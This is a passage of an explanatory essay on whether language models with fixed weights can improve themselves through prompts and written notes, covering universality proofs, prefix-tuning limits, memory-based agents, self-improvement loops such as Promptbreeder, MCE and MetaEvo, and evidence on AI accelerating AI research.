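Schuurmans then only had to show that this system could simulate a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine reads one symbol at a time from an endless tape. For each combination of symbol and current state, a table of rules determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. A universal machine can simulate every other Turing machine, so it can run any program. The one Schuurmans chose has 15 states, named A to O, and two symbols.

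In state A, for example, a machine that reads a 0 leaves it unchanged, moves right and enters state B. If it reads a 1, it also leaves it unchanged and moves right, but stays in A. Schuurmans wrote a prompt for each state that gives some worked examples and then states the rules as a conditional. If the machine is in state A at cell 7, which holds a 0, the model's output sets cell 7 to 0, adds 1 to the position, and puts the prompt for state B into op.

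Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 cases, but state F does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29. Schuurmans tested the model on all 29, and it got every one right. With randomness turned off, the same prompt always gives the same output, so the simulation stays correct however long it runs.

The proof shows very little about how clever the model is, because the model only has to apply 29 rules, which a tiny circuit could do. A person has to write the program on the tape, and Schuurmans also had to write the prompts. He found the model's behaviour brittle. The method didn't work with every model he tried, and he couldn't get reliable results from conditionals with an "else" branch. The method is also slow. At one second per model call, a million steps take eleven and a half days, and such a small machine may need a great many steps for a simple sum. The proof also requires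 unlimited memory.

Later proofs removed some of these restrictions. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) criticises Schuurmans's reliance on outside pattern matching and argues that a model can be universal without it, just by continuing to generate text. In *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024), Qiu, Xu and colleagues designed a single transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The prompt encodes a program, which the transformer carries out by writing down each step. A program that takes t steps on a Turing machine needs on the order of t × log t written steps, so the slowdown is modest. However, they constructed the weights for this purpose, and ordinary training may not produce similar ones.

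*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer with random weights. The network is steered by a *soft prompt*, a list of vectors that goes into the network in place of words. With the right soft prompt, the untrained network can approximate any function in a broad class. The prompt holds one vector for each known point of the function, and the network outputs an average of the known values, in which the nearest points count most. All the knowledge of the function is in the prompt, so greater accuracy requires a much longer prompt. For the smoothest functions the paper considers, on a ten-dimensional domain, halving the error bound takes about 64 times as many vectors.

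Fixed weights don't limit what a model can compute, given the right text and enough memory. But an agent that improves itself has to find that text using the same weights, and this search can be very hard. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that, given a model and a set of tasks, deciding whether any prompt of reasonable length does well enough is NP-complete. This means no known method is fast in every case. Trial and error can find good programs without solving the worst cases, as Voyager did in Minecraft, but the model still has to propose something close enough to a good program for the errors to be useful.

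### What a prompt can bring out of a model

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, argued that there is a limit to what context can add to a fixed model, and derived it from how transformers process text. In each layer, every token takes in information from other tokens in shares, called its *attention*, that add up to 1. A *prefix* is a set of trained vectors placed before the input in every layer. Most prefixes don't correspond to any text, but any text prompt can be written as a prefix, so if no prefix can do something, no prompt can either.

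Suppose a one-vector prefix takes a share *a* of some token's attention. Within that layer,

```
attention to each input token = (1 - a) × attention without the prefix
output                        = (1 - a) × output without the prefix  +  a × fixed vector
```

Suppose a token's attention is split 60, 30 and 10 percent among three words. If the prefix takes half of the total, the words get 30, 15 and 5 percent, which is still a ratio of 6 to 3 to 1. The prefix can push the layer's output in a fixed direction, but unlike training the weights, it can't change the relative attention among the words.

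Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers that learned to process lists of numbers. For the second to fourth rows below, the model had first learned four tasks: sorting upwards, sorting downwards, adding 1 and adding 2. It got no indication of which one to do.

| Already learned | New demand | Accuracy with a prefix, percent | Accuracy after changing weights, percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
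| Sorting upwards only | Sort downwards | 0 | 85 |
| The four tasks | Always do a chosen one | 90–98 | High |
| The four tasks | Sort upwards, then add 1 | 93 | |
| The four tasks | Replace each number with how often it occurs | 0 | 92 |

The prefix could select a skill or combine two skills the model had never used together, but it couldn't teach a model that had only sorted in ascending order to sort in descending order. In the last row, the prefix and the change to the weights had the same number of trainable values, so their size doesn't explain the difference in results. Petrov and colleagues conclude that context can elicit or combine what a model learned in training but is unlikely to teach it a completely new task.

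This conclusion applies less strongly to a deployed agent, because the exact result holds only within one layer. A prefix does change what the next layer attends to. Petrov and colleagues argue that this effect stays limited in deep networks and support the argument with experiments, but they give no general proof. They used toy models and left large ones as an open question. The proof also covers only prompts placed before the input, whereas an agent that searches its memory after reading a question reads the retrieved notes after the question.

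Agents can also write out intermediate steps and run code. With a one-line note to call an ordinary sorting function in reverse, an agent would pass the test in the first row. The limit therefore applies much less to an agent with tools than to a model that must answer without writing out steps or running code.

### Later results on both sides

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) rejects fixed attention as the reason prefixes perform poorly. It reports experiments in which prefixes changed a language model's attention patterns considerably, and more so as they got longer, but still performed badly. The two findings may be compatible, since Petrov and colleagues found only that the proportions of attention among input tokens within a layer stay fixed, and a long prefix can still draw attention to itself.

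Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, found a similar limit using a different argument. They treat a trained model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a probability for each kind of task in its training and updates these probabilities as it reads. A good prompt is evidence for the right task. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by how well the task fits the evidence, so no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. On this account, some limits can be overcome only by changing the weights.

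*On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) reviews a proof that a frozen transformer with well-chosen prefixes can approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another. Hsu and Lai point out that earlier proofs of this kind rely on particular weights, which training may never find. Their own result avoids that condition but needs soft prompts, which are vectors rather than words, so it does not directly apply to an agent that keeps written notes.

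Yu and colleagues studied prompts made of words and proved that for some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can reach every possible set of answers through prompts of reasonable length. Short prompts barely help with very long answers, because their influence fades as the answer grows. With extremely long prompts, the question has little influence on the answer. Past some length, a prompt that yields a certain answer to "What was our revenue in May?" will very probably yield the same answer for June, provided the two questions have the same length and end in the same token, and the answer is longer than the question. The theorem doesn't give that length for any real model, so it can't tell us how long a playbook should be. These results don't contradict Schuurmans, whose loop uses a new prompt at every step and keeps its results outside the model.

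Their last result concerns whether a prompt that works on N examples will work on new ones. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between the two success rates satisfies

```
gap ≤ ( sqrt(8 L ln(T + 1)) + sqrt(0.5 ln(1/δ)) ) / sqrt(N)
```

for every prompt of up to L tokens from a vocabulary of T. With 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 95 percent confidence, a gap of at most 10 points requires about 890,000 examples. That is far more than methods such as GEPA need in practice, because the bound has to cover every possible string of 100 tokens, including ones that merely encode the answers. If the examples played no part in writing or choosing the prompt, a standard bound requires only about 185. This is another reason to keep a gate's test tasks away from the model that writes the notes.

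### Notes in place of weight updates

A February 2026 post on LessWrong argues that a company with a fixed model can mostly get by with notes until the next model comes out. Updating weights on the job usually either damages what the model already knew or changes very little, because a day's work is a tiny amount of training data. The post proposes that the agent do each task with a long context and then write a few short notes, for example that the company prefers German, along with detailed documentation. Every future session loads the notes, while the documentation stays on disk until someone needs it.

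The post doesn't expect notes to make the model more intelligent. That comes with the next model, which inherits the notes and can shorten them, since it knows more to begin with and may write more densely. The author illustrates with invented numbers how long the first model could last. A window of 1 million tokens, less 500,000 for the task in hand, leaves 500,000 for notes. Ten tasks a day at 1,000 tokens of notes each add 10,000 tokens a day:

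```
days = (window - space for the task) / (tasks per day × tokens of notes per task)
     = (1,000,000 - 500,000) / (10 × 1,000)
     = 50
```

By then, the author supposes, the next model will be out. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | New notes per day, tokens | Space for notes, tokens | Days until full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10,000 | 500,000 | 50 |
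| 100 tokens per task, with details in the documentation | 1,000 | 500,000 | 500 |
| 100 tasks a day | 100,000 | 500,000 | 5 |
| Fewer notes loaded, to protect accuracy | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Claude Code's limit of 25 kilobytes, roughly 6,000 tokens | 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.6 |

The last two rows are more realistic, because accuracy falls and costs rise long before the context window is full. They allow so little space for notes loaded in every session that nearly everything has to go into the documentation, and the agent then depends on finding the right page.

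Compressing the notes gains the agent little time. If it halves them whenever the space fills up, it frees 250,000 tokens, which last only another 25 days. It would have to do this 13 times in the first year. Under uniform compression, a 1,000-token note from the first day would shrink to about an eighth of a token, so the agent has to delete most old notes entirely or move them to disk.

The amount of new material can fall over time, as it does for a new employee, who writes down much less in the tenth week than in the first. If it starts at 10,000 tokens a day and falls by 2 percent a day, the total over all future time is 10,000 / 0.02 = 500,000 tokens, and the window never quite fills. The 50-day estimate, which assumes a constant amount, is therefore too pessimistic for a stable database with a limited number of quirks, but not for a news desk, which keeps getting new material.

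The post attributes the poor memory of current agents to the difficulty of writing useful notes, since the model has to predict what information a new copy of itself will lack and how that copy will interpret the note. The post proposes training for this directly by having one run write notes, giving them to a new run on the same, similar and unrelated tasks, and rewarding the model for the combined result. CompactionRL already does something similar with summaries within a single task. Such training raises the limit on how much the next model can gain from its notes, but a released model can't raise that limit itself.

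### Learning a job as people do

Others doubt that notes can ever be enough. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" and would remain a major bottleneck for some years. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed a few months later. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei had meanwhile hinted that the problem might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

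The writer Gwern Branwen is more pessimistic, according to a commenter's summary under the 2025 post *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*. On this view, released models can't learn new skills, because their weights can't change after training and in-context learning is far too weak to make up for it. He thinks this explains most of their puzzling weaknesses, since all but the simplest tasks require learning throughout, which people do so constantly that they hardly notice it.

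The post compares a model without memory to a person with severe amnesia who can't form new memories. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions, but even data entry goes better when the worker remembers which two fields customers tend to swap. The post lists managed context, searchable stores and further training as three ways to give an agent memory, so the comparison supports memory in general but doesn't settle whether it must be in the weights.

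A stronger argument for changing the weights is that some learning is hard to write down. A note can record which fields customers swap, but it is much less clear what an experienced negotiator could write to make a beginner as good. If the model lacks the underlying skill, it has nothing for the note to select or combine, as in the first row of Petrov and colleagues' results.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post from January 2026, predicts that models will soon be able to update their weights with what they learn in use. An *overhang* is a stock of unused potential that one missing piece could release quickly. Here, that potential is two kinds of superhuman memory: what a model learned in training, and a context window that holds hundreds of pages. Nothing connects the two, so whatever a model learns in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. The post cites recent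 research as a sign that continual learning through weight updates is closer than people assume. If the methods scale and no other obstacle appears, general AI could arrive sooner.

A memory store already weakens part of this argument, because notes carry information from one context to another. But the knowledge in them is less immediate than something learned in training, because the agent has to find, read and apply the note every time. The overhang post and the February post disagree less than they seem to, because the overhang post is about how soon weight updates might work and the February post is about how much one can do without them.

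### What the 2026 results support

The February post is largely right about facts. In the CL-Bench database task, notes about tables and units roughly halved the number of queries Claude Opus 5.5 needed, so the claim that a released model can't learn anything that matters is too strong. But the wider benchmark does not show Douglas's satisfying solution, since the best system in June 2026 had closed only a quarter of the headroom.

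When the context supplies a procedure, the results depend on who found it. On familiar Continual-ARC rules, notes saved a lot only after a person had supplied the strategy. The models could follow a strategy they hadn't come up with, much as Schuurmans's model could run programs it would never have written.

Notes did worst on reasoning. They made no clear difference on unfamiliar Continual-ARC rules, whereas training a small model's weights did. This supports Patel and Branwen's view, but the small model learned by imitating a stronger one, which a lone agent at the frontier can't do. A newer model can also help more than notes. In the database task, Opus 5.5 without memory slightly outscored an older Claude model with memory.

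GPT-6 Astra's performance on unfamiliar puzzles jumped after a change of harness, even though its weights stayed the same. The likely explanation is that the model already had the ability but the standard harness kept interrupting it, so better context brought the ability out rather than adding it.

A score alone can't show whether notes added an ability or made an existing one more reliable, but a developer can test this by running the model many times without notes. Suppose it solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts. Then 200 attempts have a 98 percent chance of including at least one success, and notes that raise the rate to 90 percent have made an existing ability reliable. GPT-4o's solver for the Game of 24 was an example. If all 200 attempts fail but the model succeeds with notes, the notes supplied something it was at least very unlikely to find without them. Reading the notes will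 usually show whether that was a fact, a method or the answer itself.

The same test helps the company decide when to stop improving the notes. If the sales agent keeps failing with the right facts and a sound procedure in its context, more text is unlikely to help, and the company can wait for a stronger model or train its current model's weights. But it would have to repeat that training for each new model, whereas a new model can use the existing notes immediately.

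## How this kind of improvement compares with classical recursive self-improvement

A company that waits for a stronger model relies on a different improvement loop, in which laboratories train each new model with growing help from the previous one. Zhou and colleagues count both this loop and the sales agent's note-taking as recursive. They define a system as recursive if it modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the changed system both for its work and for its next round of modifications. They describe every round with the same equation, whether the system changes a note or its weights. In each round, the system generates a candidate change, gets feedback on it and decides what to keep. The definition doesn't determine how much a system will improve, which depends on whether each round makes the next one more productive.

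### How the gains add up

Suppose the first review of the sales agent's notes raises the agent's score by 5 points, and each later review adds ρ times as many points as the one before.

```
gain in cycle n       =  5 × ρ^(n-1)
total after n cycles  =  5 × (1 - ρ^n) / (1 - ρ)
limit, if ρ < 1       =  5 / (1 - ρ)
```

| ρ | Total after 5 cycles | Total after 22 cycles | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
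| 0.6 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 20.5 | 45.1 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 25 | 110 | None |
| 1.1 | 30.5 | 357 | None |

The agent makes 90% of its total gain within five cycles if ρ is 0.6, and within 22 cycles if ρ is 0.9. If ρ is 1 or more, growth continues until something else limits it, such as the supply of tasks or the size of the context window. A percentage score can't exceed 100 even if the agent's ability keeps growing, so a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of the jobs an agent can finish, gives a better estimate of ρ.

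A series of gains doesn't prove that the loop feeds on itself. An agent that finds the quirks of a database one after another gets better every week, even if it is no better at finding them in the tenth week than in the first. It helps to split ρ into two factors:

```
ρ = d × r
d = how much an equally good improver would gain now, relative to the last cycle
r = how much better the improver has become since the last cycle
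```

We set d to 0.7, below 1 because the agent finds the most damaging quirks first. If the agent never gets better at finding quirks, r is 1 and the total gain is 5/0.3, or 16.7 points. If it gets 20 percent better each cycle, ρ is 0.84 and the total nearly doubles to 31.3 points. Each cycle then helps the agent find more quirks in the next, but the gains still shrink toward zero. The total would grow without limit only if r were at least 1/0.7, or about 1.43, in every cycle.

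A developer can measure r by giving the improvers from cycle 1 and cycle 10 the same agent with the same notes and comparing how much each one improves it. Few experiments do this, but some published learning curves allow a rough estimate of ρ. On household tasks, the success rate of Sarukkai and colleagues' agent rose from 73 to 84 percent with its first 100 practice tasks and reached 89 percent after another 3,400. If 100 tasks count as one cycle, a constant ρ of about 0.3 fits these figures. That loop did have some feedback, because a better agent produced more successful runs to learn from.

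### Returns on reinvestment

In 2008, Yudkowsky compared a mind that edits its own algorithms to the first nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before. The reaction grew by itself because this factor was above 1, and it would have died out if the factor had been slightly below 1. His 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* calls the key quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He thought these returns could be high, partly because fairly modest differences in brain size and design between humans and chimpanzees have enormous effects.

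The reactor also shows why cycle time matters as much as ρ. When ρ is 1.0006, the gain per cycle takes about 1,160 cycles to double. The reactor completed those cycles in minutes, but a loop that runs once a day would need more than three years.

Hanson replied that progress comes mostly from many small innovations spread across a whole economy, so one project working on itself couldn't get such returns. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, made a related objection in 2017. Science already uses its results to develop better instruments and methods, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet he saw roughly steady progress. On this account, discoveries get harder about as fast as the means of making them improve, which keeps ρ near 1.

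Neither side was considering a model with fixed weights and a written memory. Such an agent can use its gains only to improve its text, and text can add only so much to fixed weights, so ρ falls as the easy lessons run out. The agent could still raise r by learning to write better lessons, and several groups have tried to make agents do this.

### Attempts to improve the improver

An early attempt came from Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*. An older method, Automatic Prompt Engineer, had a model propose prompts and select the best, but its results levelled off after three rounds. Promptbreeder also changes the instructions for changing prompts:

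```
new task prompt      = model( mutation prompt + task prompt )
new mutation prompt  = model( hyper-mutation prompt + mutation prompt )
```

A *task prompt* tells the model how to solve a problem. A *mutation prompt* tells it how to rewrite a task prompt, for example by paraphrasing it. Promptbreeder keeps a population of 50 units, each typically with two task prompts and one mutation prompt. It draws two units, compares their scores on 100 training questions, and overwrites the loser with an altered copy of the winner. A typical run lasts 20 to 30 generations.

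On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Promptbreeder scored 83.9 percent, while OPRO, which used one fixed instruction for varying prompts, scored 80.2 percent. Promptbreeder's scores kept rising throughout the run that Fernando and colleagues show in detail, so the method postponed the levelling-off. Removing the self-referential parts one at a time made results worse in nearly all cases. However, the most valuable part was rewording the task description at the start, before any evolution. This suggests an r somewhat above 1, with much of the benefit coming from variety in the starting prompts.

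The recursion also stops two levels up, because the hyper-mutation prompt never changes. The search doesn't always find something a person would recognise as a lesson. When no worked examples were included, the winning prompt for GSM8K was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. Its success may just reflect a quirk of the model, Google's PaLM 2, and there is little reason to expect it to work on another.

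*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (MCE; Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to playbooks, using two agents. The lower agent studies attempts at the task and writes the context, which can be any mixture of files and code. The upper agent writes a *skill*, a folder of instructions and scripts that guide how the lower agent learns. After each round, the upper agent reviews all earlier skills and their scores and writes a new skill. The system keeps the new context only if it scores higher than the best so far on a validation set.

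Across five benchmarks, MCE achieved an average relative gain of 89.1 percent over the unadapted DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with 70.7 percent for ACE, which adds entries to a playbook. More than half of MCE's average gain comes from one chemistry benchmark, where accuracy rose from 6 to 20 percent. MCE beat ACE by 2 percentage points on that benchmark, 4 on labelling financial reports (FiNER) and 10 on diagnosing diseases.

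Ye and colleagues tested what the upper agent contributed by removing it. On FiNER, the lower agent scored 73 percent without any skill, 71 with one fixed skill and 75 with skills that evolved. Improving the improver therefore added 2 points to the 15 that the lower agent had gained by itself. The scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that the test had about 100 questions. If so, the 2-point difference is about two questions, and r could be slightly above 1 or exactly 1 in this experiment.

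The same experiments show how quickly a fixed improver can stop making gains. ACE reached 71 percent on FiNER after one pass over the training data, 69 after two passes and 70 at the end, while its playbook grew from 12,000 to 79,000 tokens. After the first pass, ρ was about zero. In the original ACE experiments on AppWorld, the first pass added 14.4 points and further passes added another 2.6, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.15.

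*MetaEvo* (Ren, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that does the improving, which changes its weights. For each practice question, the small model being trained and a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, both write a principle for correcting the small model's answer. Training then makes the small model more likely to write principles like the stronger model's. After training, the weights stay fixed while the small model saves principles to a memory and uses them.

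Their results for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K come close to a measurement of r.

| Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K | Accuracy, percent |
| --- | --- |
| As released | 84.5 |
| Trained to write principles, no memory | 86.7 |
| Memory, without the training | 88.3 |
| Memory and training | 94.1 |

Training alone added 2.2 points and memory alone added 3.8, but the two together added 9.6, which is 3.6 more than their sum. The extra points probably come from better principles in the memory. The full method averaged 78.7 over five benchmarks, compared with 74.3 without the training. With the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, the averages were 85.5 and 83.2.

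The improver can therefore be made better, and doing so here nearly doubled the gain from memory. But the improvement came from a stronger teacher and happened only once. Ren and colleagues tracked accuracy for up to three rounds of collecting principles, using the same improver in every round. The experiment shows that r can exceed 1 with outside help, but it gives little evidence about whether a model can keep raising r on its own.

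The most direct negative result comes from a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026). Hu gave the part of ACE that writes the playbook its own persistent state, so that it could learn across tasks how to write better lessons. The agent saw each task only once, as it would in deployment. Hu tested two versions of this design on AppWorld, where tasks resemble one another, so experience should help. Neither reliably beat the corresponding version of ACE without this state, which means r was about 1 at best. With a smaller model, the playbook grew much larger and the agent did worse.

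Hu then ran ordinary ACE on Toolathlon, a harder and more varied set of tool-use tasks, and found no consistent gain over an agent that didn't adapt. If the first gain is near zero, the value of ρ hardly matters. One possible cause is faults in the benchmark itself. An audit of 74 frequently failed tasks found such faults in all 74, but good evidence of a mistake by the agent in only 35. In the other 39, an agent that tried to learn from its failure would have been learning from a faulty test.

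Newer systems make more of the improver editable. *Learning from Revision Consequences* (2026) describes one called MetaSkill-Evolve, in which a "meta-skill" governs how the agent analyses failures, retrieves experience and spends its budget. The system also uses evidence about how much later versions improved, which is the right kind of evidence for r because a change to an improver can look sensible and still make later versions worse. In *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026), a separate agent can rewrite the goals, shared notes and memory files between rounds to steer the next round.

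### Notes and training side by side

| | Improving notes and instructions | Training a new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cycle time | Seconds for a note, hours for a tested playbook | Weeks to months |
| Cost | From one model call to thousands of test runs | A large computing cluster and many experiments |
| Who can run it | Anyone who can call a model and save a file | A few laboratories, though many people can fine-tune a small open model |
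| Copying between instances | Copy the file, but every agent has to find and read it | Every copy of the model has the improvement and needs no context for it |
| Legibility | People can read the text, but its effect may surprise them | People can't read the change directly |
| Reversibility | Delete one entry or restore the old file | Restore the whole old model; removing one fact is hard |
| After a change of model | Most notes still work, some less well | The weights go, but the data, code and methods remain |

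Improving an agent through its context takes much less time per cycle than training a new model. MCE ran five rounds on FiNER in 1.9 hours, and ACE took 25.8 hours. A laboratory that trains a new model every few months completes perhaps three or four rounds a year. But a shorter cycle only brings an agent to its limit sooner and doesn't raise that limit. With ρ at 0.6 and one cycle a day, the sales agent would get nine tenths of the way to its limit in five days.

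A lesson can be copied to a thousand agents in minutes whether it is stored in a file or in a model's weights, but if it is in a file, each agent has to search for it before using it.

Notes are easier to undo than the changes made in classical recursive self-improvement. In both cases, though, a rollback doesn't reverse what the system has already done. Restoring last week's file doesn't recall the emails an agent sent or correct the records it changed while using a bad note. If the notes are in a shared store, other agents may also have copied the bad note into their own files.

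Notes can outlast the model that wrote them, but they don't always transfer well to another. Ye and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 learn contexts for three tasks, then gave them to smaller models. ACE's playbook raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 56 to 71 percent on FiNER, but lowered it from 0.24 to 0.19 on predicting criminal charges in Chinese legal cases. MCE's context raised Llama's score on both tasks. The researchers attribute MCE's better transfer partly to its shorter and better organised text, which weaker models can follow more easily. They tested only transfers from a stronger model to weaker ones, while most companies will be moving from weaker models to stronger ones.

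### Putting both on one scale

Five points from notes and five points from a new model look equal on one benchmark, but they can mean very different things. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a tenfold increase in compute raises a benchmark score by s points, then

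```
compute-equivalent gain = 10^(gain in points / s)
```

If s is 10, a gain of 5 points is equivalent to using 3.2 times the training compute, and a total gain of 12.5 points is equivalent to using about 18 times.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results on techniques applied after a model's main training, including prompting, tool use and scaffolding. Most of the techniques improved benchmark scores as much as using five times the training compute would have, and some as much as using twenty times. They were also cheap. Fine-tuning, for example, typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The figures are for 2023 models, and the researchers ran no experiments of their own.

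Compute-equivalent gain works badly as a measure of memory, because its value depends so much on what the notes contain. No amount of training on public text would teach a model that one company stores its payments in cents, so the gain from a note recording that fact has no finite value. On unfamiliar Continual-ARC rules, notes made no clear difference, so the gain was about 1, which means no improvement.

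FiNER is an example of the first kind. Without adaptation, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.3 70B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 all scored between 56 and 59 percent, so model size made little difference. The context that MCE wrote with DeepSeek raised their scores by 12, 18 and 17 points respectively. The task depends on labels and conventions that seem specific to it, which a context can spell out. On the criminal charges, the larger model did start ahead, but Qwen3-8B scored 0.45 with the borrowed context while DeepSeek scored 0.36 without it, so adding the context helped the small model more than switching to the large one would have.

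Over several years, the comparison between the two loops depends mostly on whether the notes keep improving the agent. Suppose notes add 12.5 points within a few weeks and then stop helping further, while a new model every six months adds 10. If the notes carry over to each new model, the agent stays a little more than one model generation ahead of an agent without notes. That lead is valuable but doesn't grow, and the long-run pace of improvement depends entirely on new models. Notes can change that pace only if they help people or agents train them faster.

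### When agents with memory do AI research

Memory can contribute to the training of new models in two ways. First, research agents can use it to do the research, for example by recording which experiments failed and why, so that later agents don't repeat them. Second, the written record can become training data. MetaEvo does this on a small scale by training a model on written principles, and Continual-ARC's small model learned similarly from a stronger model's replies. A laboratory could in principle do the same with the notes of thousands of deployed agents. The fast loop would then collect lessons in memory, and the slow loop would train them into the weights, where they would no longer take up context.

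How much this speeds things up depends on how much of progress comes from research work at all. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI help doesn't by itself give a laboratory more chips or data. Research also has diminishing returns, and every new idea needs computing power to test it. To double overall progress, AI therefore has to speed up the research work by far more than double. A simple formula shows the size of the effect:

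```
speed of progress = (research work)^a        with chips and data unchanged, and a < 1
```

Doubling the speed of progress takes four times the research work if a is 0.5, and about ten times if a is 0.3. A memory system that made all research work 20 percent more productive would speed up progress by about 10 percent in the first case and 6 percent in the second.

The best outside evidence on the slow loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an index of Anthropic's benchmark scores has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 percent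 interval 1.5 to 2.8). Alternative analyses give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. The estimate is 1.4 if the earlier trend includes models from all developers.

METR guesses that about 80 percent of the current acceleration is due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, though they think other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On the central figures, AI help would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. The formula above implies that this would take roughly three times as much research work if a is 0.5 and six times as much if a is 0.3.

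None of these figures isolates a contribution from memory. According to Bot Mutiny, the assessment doesn't break the acceleration down by stage of model training either. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The index measures how good the models are, so a research agent's notes would affect it mainly by helping to produce a better model. A laboratory could learn more by using the control that works for the sales agent, giving a random half of its research agents an empty memory for a month and comparing how much useful work each half does.

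### Whether the acceleration will compound

In the growth model, the last year's gain was about 1.9 times the usual yearly gain, but one increase isn't enough to tell whether gains will keep growing at that rate. If the gain grows by the same factor next year, ρ is far above 1. If laboratories got a single boost when models became useful for research, progress will continue at the new pace and ρ will return to about 1.

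In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who took no part in the assessment, works out the first case. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She also thought Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

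Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He also notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt's low forecast is a reason to distrust confident predictions of a slowdown, and it shows how poorly informed outsiders were about the slow loop.

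Other findings suggest that AI self-improvement still depends on people. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and the company writes that it hasn't reached that point. Before these measurements, experts at a July 2025 workshop already disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, according to *When AI Builds AI* by Toner, Beers and colleagues.

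### Better memory or slow contact with the world

Seth Herd, whose 2025 post compares a model without memory to a person with severe amnesia, thinks better memory could greatly affect the speed of a takeoff, a rapid rise to far more capable AI. In his view, language models already have much of what general intelligence needs, and memory could fill some of the gaps that hold them back. A research agent that forgets everything between sessions can't build up expertise in a project, however clever it is in any one session. If memory is the missing part, adding it could make models much more capable all at once.

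In the growth model, this claim is about one large gain, not a high ρ in the note-taking loop, so the low values of ρ in the experiments on notes don't refute it. A more relevant fact is that the best system on CL-Bench closed only a quarter of its headroom, so most of the gap was still open in June 2026. Closing the gap might still have a large effect on the slow loop, where even a modest increase in research work carries over to every later model.

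In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doesn't expect this to lead quickly to superintelligence in other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed reasons that AI systems become good at what they get to practise. Companies can have them practise coding because the text of a program is the work itself. For most jobs, the available text only describes the work. There is plenty of advice online about closing an investment round or negotiating with an armed group, but hardly any record of the steps people took and the results.

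Reed argues that better algorithms that need less data still won't help when the relevant data doesn't exist. He also doubts that AI researchers in a data centre could simulate that data, because they couldn't tell whether a simulated success would be a real one. Even in software, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Some facts also don't exist until people act. For example, nobody, including the customers, knows what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them.

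Reed also considers the possibility that automated researchers might invent a perfect method of continual learning, so that an AI could leave the data centre knowing little and learn everything very fast. He asks how they would know which method was best without testing it on a varied set of real problems. This point is weaker than the others, because Continual-ARC and CL-Bench compare learning methods on artificial tasks, which can at least eliminate bad ones. But a method that does well on these tasks may still fail in a real company, just as ACE's gains on AppWorld did not appear on Toolathlon.

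If Reed is right, agents with memory become more important because they work where real feedback occurs. The sales agent learns from a manager's complaint that no laboratory could have simulated. But the company that uses the agent owns the record of that complaint, and Reed expects organisations with such records to have much more bargaining power than they realise. He also thinks laboratories may take over whole lines of business to get the data themselves.

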